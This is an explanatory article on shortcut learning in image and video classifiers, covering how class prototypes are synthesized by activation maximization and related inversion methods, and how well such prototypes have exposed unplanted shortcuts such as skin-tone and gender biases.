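# Can synthesized class prototypes reveal learned shortcuts before deployment?

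## What is a learned shortcut, and what would exposing one require?

A learned shortcut is a decision rule that gives a machine-learning model right answers on its training and test data but relies on a proxy instead of the concept its designers intended. In the standard examples from image and video recognition, a network recognizes cows by the grass under them, or a sport by its playing field. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current use, applying it to a set of failures that researchers had previously described separately, for instance as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect.

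### Classifiers and class scores

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a video clip, and picks one label from a fixed list. An action recognition model is a classifier for video, and its labels are things people do: "playing baseball", "playing violin", "ice skating". For an input $x$ and each label $k$, the network computes a number $z_k(x)$, the class score or logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

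$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 for the three labels above become probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 percent, so the model predicts "playing baseball". Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Developers collect clips that people have labeled, and the network learns from them the rule that produces its scores. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that raise the probability of the correct label. Any regularity that separates the labels will lower the error. The algorithm uses only pixels and labels, which don't indicate that the swing of a bat is a more appropriate cue than the lawn behind it.

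Developers then test the model on clips they kept out of training. They usually get these by splitting one collection at random, so the training and test clips come from the same distribution.

### Two rules, one test score

A model may label a person playing the violin on a baseball field as "playing baseball", an example from *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025).

A model can give that answer and still get a good test score. Suppose every baseball clip in a collection shows a field and every violin clip shows a room or a stage. A model that has learned to tell the actions apart by how the body moves and one that has learned to use the scene will both label every test clip correctly. They first disagree when given the violinist on the field. Real collections contain exceptions, but too few to make the shortcut obvious. If the scene suggests the wrong action in 2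 percent of clips, the scene model loses about two points of accuracy, which a developer could easily attribute to blurry footage.

The movement here is the *intended feature*, the property that the designers want the model to use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives later. A shift can expose a shortcut only if the new data includes examples where the cue appears without the label, or the label without the cue. A thousand new clips from ballparks in another country would leave the scene model's accuracy about the same, because the field and the label still occur together in them.

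Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched the category, because it had learned to classify by location. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

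Their paper sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh data of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both tests but fails when the data change in a relevant way, while a rule that uses the intended feature keeps working. So developers' routine held-out test catches overfitting but does not detect shortcuts.

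The rule a model learns can depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracies on the standard test had a mean of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of about a tenth of a point. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Pixelation corrupts an image rather than adding a misleading cue, but they also found that language models differing only in their seeds varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. An auditor therefore has to examine the exact model that will be deployed, because a clean result for another model from the same pipeline is weak evidence.

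Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) tested 20 models that answer questions about video in words, using clips that keep the people, objects and place of an action but leave out the action itself, such as players dribbling on a basketball court with no dunk. Most of the models scored above 85 percent when the action took place and below 50 percent when it did not. People scored 86.6 percent on the clips without the action, but their task was easier because they only judged whether one named action was absent, while the models chose among eleven descriptions. The models included Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4o mini, but none of the strongest systems of late 2026.

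### In what sense the model has an "objective"

The objective is the error that the training algorithm reduces. The finished scene model is a classifier that maps a clip to a list of scores. It has no objective of its own, so it is not strictly accurate to say that it has learned the wrong one.

The looser sense comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program generally ran past it to the end. They call reaching the coin the intended objective. Moving right, the goal the program's behavior appears to serve, is the behavioral objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019)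 uses "behavioral objective" in the same way and concedes that, by this definition, arguably even a brick has one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues also liken the program to classifiers that use unreliable features.

For a classifier, "objective" is shorthand for the rule that its answers fit, such as "name the scene" when the designers wanted "name the action". The term doesn't imply that the classifier wants or plans anything. More than one rule may fit the same answers. Langosco and colleagues had to run extra experiments to favor "move right" over "move to the wall" as a description of their program's behavior. Someone auditing the baseball model faces the same ambiguity, because its answers could fit a rule based on grass, the dirt diamond or a crowd in the stands.

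### When context is legitimate evidence

Using the background can help a classifier as well as mislead it. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to treating every frequent pairing of object and background as "spurious". In one of their examples, a dog can be identified only by the owners standing nearby. In another, the surroundings help identify a bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. In a third, a cheetah is photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, and the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes the same trade-off in satellite images, where neighboring buildings tend to share a class, so context "helps on average and hurts on the exceptions".

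In action recognition, it is hard to tell a learned shortcut from useful context by accuracy alone. When Zhou and colleagues removed everything but the person from the clips given to a recognition model, its accuracy on a 50-action test fell from 49.9 to 23.5 percent. They interpreted the drop as a sign that background matters for understanding actions. This is plausible, because a person making small hand movements may be cutting a pineapple or doing something else. But the same drop would appear if the model had lost a shortcut that happened to work on that test.

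Researchers still have no single formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which gives two candidates. One defines a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails under distribution shift, and the other defines it as a feature whose link to the label is not causal.

Bell and Wang (2024) raise problems for both definitions in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. No correlation survives every conceivable shift, so the first definition depends on someone specifying which shifts count. The second is difficult because a correlation can be reliable without being causal. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one predicts the other fairly reliably even though neither causes the other. Among 287 machine-learning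 papers, Bell and Wang found only 12 that defined the problem causally. In most of the rest, the objection to a correlation was that it failed to generalize (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80) or was not what a human would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

Calling a cue a shortcut takes a human judgment about the task. If an archive wants its footage sorted by venue, the model should respond to the baseball field. If the label is supposed to state what the person is doing, the field may reasonably help decide unclear cases, but it becomes a shortcut when it outweighs a violin in plain view. An audit can show that the model responds to the field, but not whether that response is a shortcut.

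### Discovery, confirmation, measurement

An audit for shortcuts has three jobs, and a method can be good at one and useless for another. *Discovery* means suspecting that a model follows some cue. *Confirmation* means showing that it does. *Measurement* means finding how often the cue determines the model's answer.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, but she doesn't know this and would have to discover it. If a colleague mentioned the tag, she would only have to confirm that the model relies on it, which is much easier because she would know which images to inspect.

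Confirming that a model relies on a cue still requires showing that its answer changes when the cue changes. Finding the cue inside the model is not enough. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers may be able to identify the scanner or the hospital from a model's internal activity even if its diagnoses depend on neither. A video model could likewise encode the baseball field without using it to reach an answer.

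For measurement, Adebayo and colleagues define a *spurious score*. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives input $x$, $x^{+c}$ for the same input with cue $c$ added, and $j$ for the class that goes with the cue. The score is

$$P\big(f(x^{+c})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

In the running example, the auditor takes clips that the model does not label "playing baseball", puts the people in them on a baseball field, and counts how many clips switch to that label. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions, uses a related "shortcut rate": the share of trials with deliberately mismatched cues and tasks in which the robot attempts the task suggested by the visual cue. Both figures exclude other kinds of error. For example, the first would not count a clip in which the model labels the violinist "juggling", because the baseball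 field does not explain that mistake.

### What "reliably" means

The audit method needs a test of its own. Give it a batch of models, some with a shortcut and some without, and each verdict falls into one of four boxes: a hit (the shortcut is there and the auditor reports it), a miss, a false alarm (the auditor reports a shortcut that is not there) or a correct rejection. Two rates follow:

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct rejections}}$$

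Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is enough alone. An auditor who flags every model has a perfect hit rate. When shortcuts are uncommon, even a moderate false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. If 10 of 100 models are faulty, an auditor with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent raises 8 justified alarms and 27 unjustified ones. Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms of this kind when they tested heat maps that mark the pixels behind a model's answer. The maps tended to highlight the hospital tag even for models that did not rely on it.

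Computing the rates requires knowing whether each model actually relies on a shortcut, which is rarely possible for natural shortcuts. Researchers get around this with a *planted cue*. Adebayo and colleagues, for instance, pasted a tag onto the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if its spurious score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if the score stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class. But a pasted tag is more uniform than a natural cue such as a ballpark, so a hit rate measured with tags may not apply to natural shortcuts.

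### Two tools

The first tool is the *class prototype*, an image made by adjusting pixels until the model's score for one class is high. If an auditor sees that the prototype for "playing baseball" shows grass and a dirt diamond but no one swinging a bat, the scene alone is apparently enough to raise the score. The auditor doesn't have to suspect the field beforehand, so the method might reveal shortcuts no one thought to look for. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a case that suggests both the promise and the difficulty of this approach. Standard networks label a certain abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, perhaps because they respond to strings or a curved outline. But a prototype for "guitar" would be just one of an enormous set of images that get this label with high certainty, many of which look to people like white noise, airplanes or cats.

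The second tool is the *counterfactual test set*, in which someone changes, removes or swaps one cue in each input and keeps the rest the same. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations. Each item groups an original with its altered versions, and the auditor compares the model's answers within the group. For example, a group might show the same violinist on a stage, in a street and on a baseball field. If the label changes with the background, that confirms that the model relies on the background, and the share of clips in which the label changes measures how much. However, the auditor has to name the cue first. A test set that swaps backgrounds will not expose a model that recognizes baseball by the broadcaster's logo in the corner if the logo remains in every version.

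## How is a class prototype synthesized?

To synthesize a class prototype, an auditor keeps the trained classifier fixed, picks a class $k$, and searches for the input with the highest class score:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x z_k(x)$$

Researchers call this search *activation maximization*. It requires the model's weights but no test clips. Nearly all of the methods come from work on single images, where the prototype for "playing baseball" is one picture instead of a clip.

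### Gradient ascent on pixels

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, so trying every image is hopeless. The search starts from random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step, the program uses backpropagation, the same procedure that guides training, to compute how the class score would change if each number in the image changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and the program moves the image a little way along it:

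$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial z_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Unlike training, this procedure changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, the search generally finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. A very different image might score higher, and another random start may lead to it.

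The search could maximize the class's probability instead of its score. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) found that maximizing the score gave better-looking images. The usual explanation is that a probability can rise because the other classes become less likely. If the scores for baseball, violin and skating are 4, 2 and 0, lowering the last two by 2 raises the probability of baseball from 87 to 98 percent without adding anything to the picture that looks like baseball. The article also notes that the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, may make the search harder.

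### Why the unconstrained image looks like noise

Without further constraints, the search usually ends in static or fine repeated patterns that mean nothing to a person but get a very high score. This is partly because the image has so many pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the program changes each of the 150,528 numbers by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score. Nobody would notice the change, but if the score rises by 0.01 per unit of change in a typical number, it would rise by about 15 points in total. With the other scores unchanged, that multiplies the odds of "playing baseball" against any other class by more than three million.

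Training does little to prevent this, because it fits the scores on photographs, a tiny fraction of all possible images, and leaves the scores of most other images unconstrained. The network's structure also contributes. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and often skip positions or pool neighboring values to save computation. Olah and colleagues showed that this skipping and pooling puts checkerboard patterns into the gradient. They suspect this is an important cause of the noise but say they don't fully understand it.

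The noise patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier misclassify them. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce less of this noise, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

The static solves the search problem because the model gives it a high baseball score, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether the model uses the field or the swing in real footage. To get a readable picture, researchers have to restrict the search to images that resemble the ones the model will receive, and each restriction adds an assumption about what images look like.

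### Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels

The simplest restriction subtracts a penalty $R(x)$, called a regularizer, from the class score:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; z_k(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x)=\sum_{(p,q)}|x_p-x_q|$$

The sum runs over all pairs $(p,q)$ of horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. Static has large differences almost everywhere, so its penalty is large. The penalty is based on the assumption that neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, which holds for most of a photograph but fails at edges, so it weakens real outlines along with the noise. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) synthesized images of cash machines for *Plug-In Inversion* and found that small values of $\lambda$ gave noisy images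 and large values gave blurry ones.

The total variation penalty could affect what an audit finds. An evenly green lawn adds almost nothing to the penalty, while a thin bat in front of a crowd adds a good deal. If the penalty is strong, a model that uses both the lawn and the bat might yield a prototype that shows mostly lawn.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the problem in terms of probability. Maximizing $z_k(x)-\lambda R(x)$ gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

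$$e^{z_k(x)}\cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The second factor acts as a prior, describing which images are likely before accounting for the class score. The prototype therefore reflects both what the classifier responds to and what the regularizer favors.

### Random shifts and rotations

A second remedy changes the image slightly at random before each step. The program shifts, rotates or rescales it, then computes the gradient for the altered version. Over many steps, this approximately maximizes the average score over the set of transformations $\tau$:

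$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[z_k(\tau(x))\big]$$

At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes keep objects recognizable but disrupt noise that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. The method assumes that moving the camera a little doesn't change the class of an image, such as a baseball game.

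Ghiasi and colleagues added random color changes, which they call ColorShift. With ColorShift, the result no longer depended much on the strength of the total-variation penalty, and the method worked even without the penalty. But ColorShift also produces unnatural colors, which could make it harder for an auditor to tell a lawn from an ice rink.

### Searching over waves instead of pixels

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves carry fine detail. Olah and colleagues made the program adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that slow waves were easier to change. This reflects how photographs have most of their energy in slow waves. The method doesn't change any image's class score, so in principle the best image is the same, but the search tends to reach smoother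 images first. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different solutions.

The method often fails on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to synthesize an image for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and found that the images had far more energy in fast waves than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, is stricter. It sets each wave's magnitude, or strength, to the average over real photographs and searches only over the phases, which determine where the crests fall, because human recognition of objects depends mainly on phase. This assumes that every class has the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the average photograph, which may be less accurate for an empty sheet of ice than for a crowded ballpark.

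Researchers can also control detail by starting the search at low resolution. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied input synthesis to a model that predicts brain responses, with a face-selective brain region as the target. The target's response was 13.3 times the average of the other regions when the search began at 64 by 64 pixels and moved up to 256 by 256, compared with 3.6 times when it began at full size. Starting small fixed the overall layout before there were enough pixels for fine texture to drive the response. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) gets a similar effect by building one image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusting all the layers together.

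### Matching stored statistics

The methods so far constrain the picture itself. DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dreaming to Distill*, also constrains what happens inside the network. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale internal activations during training and store a running mean and variance for each type of feature. These numbers are a rough statistical record of the training images. DeepInversion synthesizes a batch of images and penalizes the distance between their statistics and the stored ones:

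$$R_{feature}(\hat x)=\sum_l\|\mu_l(\hat x)-\bar\mu_l\|_2+\sum_l\|\sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\bar\sigma_l^2\|_2$$

For each layer $l$, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the synthesized batch, and the barred symbols are the stored values. The method assumes that the activations are close enough to Gaussian for a mean and a variance to describe them.

Yin and colleagues tested the images by using them to train a second network, the student, to copy the first. On ten classes of small pictures, one student reached 13.6 percent accuracy when trained on unconstrained noise images, 30.0 percent with images smoothed by total variation and a penalty on large pixel values, and 91.4 percent when the stored statistics were also used. The original network scored 95.4 percent. The statistics therefore make the images much better substitutes for training data, but this is weaker evidence that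 the images show what the classifier relies on. The statistics cover all classes together, and matching them can add background that isn't needed to raise the score for one class. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that DeepInversion images often contained irrelevant background features, for example in the "candle" class.

### Using a learned image generator

The strongest restriction comes from a second network that has learned to draw. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) took a generator $G$ that turns a list of numbers $y$, called a code, into a realistic image. They left the pixels alone and searched for the best code:

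$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; z_k(G(y))-\lambda\|y\|$$

The prototype is then $G(\hat y)$. This assumes that the generator can produce every image worth seeing. The results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones. The same generator also produced usable but less sharp images for a network that classifies video frames into 101 human actions. More recent systems such as *DEXTER* (2025) search for a text prompt and use a text-to-image model to generate the image from it.

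Nguyen and colleagues give an example similar to the baseball field. If a classifier responds strongly to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph doesn't show whether the grass contributed to the response. If the synthesized image for "lawn mower" contains grass, they argue, one can be more confident that the network has learned to use it. This argument works best with a weak prior. But their generator also learned from photographs, so it may draw grass around a mower because the two usually appear together. Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators because they consider it impossible to separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's in such images.

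Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target and how recognizable it was. They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. An auditor who does the same selects for clarity, which may have little to do with how much the model relies on what the image shows.

### The Prototype Generation algorithm

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) designed *Prototype Generation* specifically for inspecting what a classifier has learned about a class. They define a prototype as an input that gets the highest possible class score while keeping the network's internal activations close to those that natural images produce. Their algorithm uses no generator and adjusts pixels directly, since they found that the Fourier method gave images unrepresentative of the class. It works as follows:

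1. Fill an image of 224 by 224 pixels with random values.
2. Adjust it to minimize a "probability variance loss", until the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability. With 1,000 classes, that is about 0.1 percent each.
3. Prepare the image as the model expects. For ImageNet models, this means shifting and rescaling the colors by the mean and standard deviation of the training set.
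4. Apply a random affine transformation, which here combines a change of size, a rotation and a shift.
5. Compute the class-score loss $L_c=-z_k$ and add the high-frequency loss $L_{hf}$, which penalizes large differences between adjacent pixels.
6. Change the image to lower the total, and repeat steps 3 to 6 for 512 steps.

The balanced start in step 2 is unusual. Random noise may already score higher for one class, and traces of that class could remain in the finished image. Starting from a tie presumably reduces this risk, but Tagade and Rumbelow don't report a comparison with and without the balanced start.

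Tagade and Rumbelow chose the transformations by testing 125 combinations on one class, goldfish, in one network, ResNet-18. For each combination, they compared the network's activations for the prototype with its average activations for 100 real goldfish photographs. The best combination rescales the image to between 70 and 130 percent of its size, rotates it by up to 180 degrees, and shifts it by up to half its width and height. Its similarity score was 0.564, barely above the fifth-best combination's 0.560. They describe the method as data-independent, and it does run without images once the settings are fixed, but they needed real images to choose those settings.

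Allowing rotations of up to 180 degrees also relies much more on orientation not mattering than the 5-degree limit used by Olah and colleagues. That suits a goldfish, which may be seen from any angle, but a baseball scene normally has grass below and sky above, and a model might depend on that arrangement. A search that keeps turning the picture upside down favors cues that work either way up, so the prototype might not show this part of a shortcut. An auditor could check by running the search again with small rotations. In their case study, Tagade and Rumbelow used the prototypes to predict mistakes on photographs of academic gowns and caps.

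### Three procedures called inversion

Researchers use "model inversion" for several procedures that apply the same techniques to different goals. One of these, which Ghiasi and colleagues call class inversion, searches for an input that scores highly for a given class.

Feature inversion records a network's internal activations for a real image, then synthesizes a new image that produces nearly the same activations. *Hypersolid* (2026), for example, minimizes the sum of the difference between the two sets of activations and a total-variation penalty, starting at 28 by 28 pixels and working up to 224 by 224. The new image shows what information the network has kept about the original. If the inverted picture of a violinist on a baseball field still contains the field, the network has encoded the field, but its class scores may not depend on it.

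The third goal is to recover the training data. *Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) traces this goal to security research, where an attacker tries to reconstruct private inputs from a model. Engineers now use inversion mainly to make substitute data when they can't get the original set, for instance to train a smaller copy of a model. They judge the images by how well the copy performs. For that purpose, a baseball image that includes a field is good if the training images had fields, whether or not the classifier used them. DeepInversion comes from this line of work, which is one reason to be cautious about reading its backgrounds as evidence of a shortcut.

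### Why one prototype per class is not enough

Any of several cues can be enough for a high class score. A model might give a high baseball score to an empty diamond, and also to a close-up of a bat and glove. A single search produces one high-scoring picture, which may show only one of these cues or a blend. Olah and colleagues describe a unit inside a network for which one synthesized image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. Several varied images, some without eyes, showed that it responded mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a spoon of similar texture and color.

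Zhou, Luo and colleagues add a statistical reason. In high dimensions, the most probable point of a distribution can be nothing like a typical sample. For example, the most probable image in a 150,528-dimensional bell curve centered on uniform gray is plain gray, but almost every image drawn from it is static. They therefore use a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, to draw many samples that both look natural and score highly. For 100 internal features of a vision network, human raters gave these samples an average clarity score of 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO images. The test didn't cover class scores, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns the model relies on.

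Running the search from several random starts is the easiest way to get variety, but the results may all look alike. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found that relying on different starts or random sampling underestimates how many kinds of image can activate a unit. A *diversity term* addresses this by rewarding differences within a set of images that the program synthesizes together. For image $a$, Olah and colleagues compute a table $G^a$, known as a Gram matrix, from the activations of one layer:

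$$G^a_{ij}=\sum_{u,v} h^a_i(u,v)\,h^a_j(u,v)$$

Here $h^a_i(u,v)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $(u,v)$. The table records which features occur together but discards where they occur, so moving the same bat to another corner barely counts as a difference. The diversity term is the negative sum of the similarities between the tables:

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G^a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G^b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G^a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G^b)\|}$$

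The notation $\mathrm{vec}$ means writing the table as one long list. The program maximizes the class scores of all the images plus a multiple of $C$. If two images use the same combination of features, changing one of them raises the total, provided its class score doesn't fall too far.

To produce varied images, the adaptive form of DeepInversion favors those for which the original network and its student give different outputs. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (2024) instead trains a generator against the classifier and penalizes similarity among the generated images.

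Olah and colleagues found that forcing the images to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. The share of prototypes that show a feature is also a poor measure of how often the model relies on it. If four of ten baseball prototypes show a field, the field doesn't necessarily decide 40 percent of the model's answers, because the diversity term may have pushed the other six away from it.

### Vision transformers and current practice

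Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. They normally lack batch normalization, so DeepInversion has no stored statistics to match. *InvCoSS* (2025) instead records similar statistics at the end of training, which helps only if the developers did this while they still had the data.

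Other methods do not use statistics. Ghiasi and colleagues applied random shifts and color changes while enlarging the image in seven stages. Other classifiers recognized 77.0 percent of the images this method synthesized from a vision transformer, compared with 35.2 percent for an older method that used smoothness penalties. On another type of network without batch normalization, the older method did slightly better, with 51.3 percent recognized compared with 49.2 percent. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the Fourier method to a vision transformer and got recognizable colors and textures, but the images were more diffuse than those from convolutional networks.

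Work on substitute data has concentrated on reducing computing time. Heo and Choi (2025) report in *Patch Rebirth* that synthesizing 128 images from a medium-sized transformer takes about an hour on one high-end graphics card. Hu and colleagues had sped up the process by up to 3.79 times by dropping patches that received little attention early in the search. Hu's group regards these patches as noisy background and sees the removal of accidental links between object and scene as a further advantage. However, an auditor checking whether a class depends on a baseball field would need those background patches. Heo and Choi also found that the dropped patches were not inherently empty. When they kept only the top part of an image of a bee, which at first showed nothing recognizable, a bee appeared there after further steps.

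Methods for synthesizing class prototypes still generally use gradient ascent on a frozen model, with random transformations and some control of fine detail, but no single method has become standard. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the classic regularizers to diffusion models, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses a Fourier search for images of neurons. Researchers usually use the Fourier method and MACO as baselines, along with DeepInversion where the network supports it.

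Görgün and colleagues compared these with their own method, VITAL, on networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how often the inspected network assigned a prototype to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with words, recognized it:

| Method | ResNet50, own label | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own label | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
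| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |

ResNet50 is a convolutional network and ViT-L-16 is a large vision transformer. Images made to get a high score for one class can still produce the low figures in the "own label" columns, because raising one score doesn't stop the others from rising further. Görgün and colleagues found irrelevant features in the Fourier and MACO images that led the networks to other classes.

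VITAL takes about 40 seconds per image, so ten prototypes for each of 50 classes would take under six hours. It synthesizes a picture whose internal activations have the same distribution as those of real images of the class, rather than maximizing the class score. This makes its pictures much easier to recognize, but if the real baseball images show fields and the network encodes them, the picture can contain a field even when the field doesn't affect the class score. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for units inside the network and reduce it by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target. Without such weighting, a field in a VITAL picture is stronger evidence that the baseball images contain fields than that the classifier learned to rely on them.

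## Have synthesized prototypes revealed shortcuts that nobody planted?

Since 2015, researchers have reported that synthesized prototypes revealed shortcuts nobody planted, but only some of them separately tested whether the model relied on what the images showed.

### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known example comes from Google's *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The researchers synthesized images for several classes of a photo classifier, starting from noise and requiring neighboring pixels to be correlated. Their images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but also the arms of a weightlifter holding them. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

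The example is attractive as a case of discovery because nobody had to suspect arms in advance. But Mordvintsev and colleagues reported no follow-up test. They could have shown the network photographs of dumbbells on a rack and of arms lifting something else. Missing the dumbbells on the rack would show that the network needed the arm, and labeling the other photographs "dumbbell" would show that the arm was enough. The synthesized image doesn't establish either, because it would look the same if arms raised the score slightly and the network still recognized every dumbbell on a rack.

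### Academic gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow went further by deriving predictions from two of their prototypes and testing those predictions on photographs. Both prototypes came from ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a lighter-skinned face, so the researchers predicted that the network would recognize gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 images of lighter-skinned people in gowns and 50 of darker-skinned people in gowns from the internet, keeping the two sets similar in quality, setting and size. The network was right on 72.5 percent of the images of lighter-skinned people and 60 percent of those of darker-skinned people. It gave "academic gown" an average probability of 0.62 on the first set and 0.54 on the second.

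The difference goes in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence. With 50 images on each side, a gap of 12.5 points is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The number of images must also have been different, since 72.5 percent of 50 is not a whole number. Tagade and Rumbelow also looked at ImageNet's training images and found that lighter-skinned people were overrepresented. This could plausibly explain the bias, but it doesn't make the accuracy gap any more certain.

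Their second prediction came from comparing two related classes. A mortarboard is the flat square cap that goes with the gown, and its prototype had a much fainter face than the gown's. They predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face appeared under it. They tested this on images that contained no gowns:

| Measure | Caps alone | Caps worn above a visible face |
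|---|---|---|
| Images labeled correctly | 92.3% | 70.5% |
| Average probability of "mortarboard" | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Average probability of "academic gown" | 0.05 | 0.25 |

This is the better of the two results. If these sets were about as large as the first two, the accuracy gap is close to three standard errors. The prediction was also more specific, because it specified which wrong label the network would give.

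However, neither test isolates the cue. Photographs of caps without faces are often product shots, with a plain background and the cap filling the frame, so the two sets probably differed in more than faces. Comparing the same cap with and without a face under it would have been a cleaner test.

### Gender and sexual content in CLIP

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, applied input synthesis to CLIP, the model that matches pictures with words. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and its training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar. An auditor can therefore synthesize an image for any sentence $p$ by maximizing

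$$\cos\big(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\big)$$

where $V$ is the part of CLIP that handles images, $T$ is the part that handles text, and $A$ is a random change such as a small rotation or a shift in color. Kazemi and colleagues added penalties on total variation and pixel values. They used no image generator.

They made 100 images for each of ten neutral sentences and had a second CLIP model sort them into "man" and "woman". It put 98 of the 100 images for "a successful student in university" under "man". It classified every image of a nurse, a kindergarten teacher or a midwife as a woman. For a firefighter, a construction worker and a mechanic, it classified at least 97 of the 100 images of each as a man.

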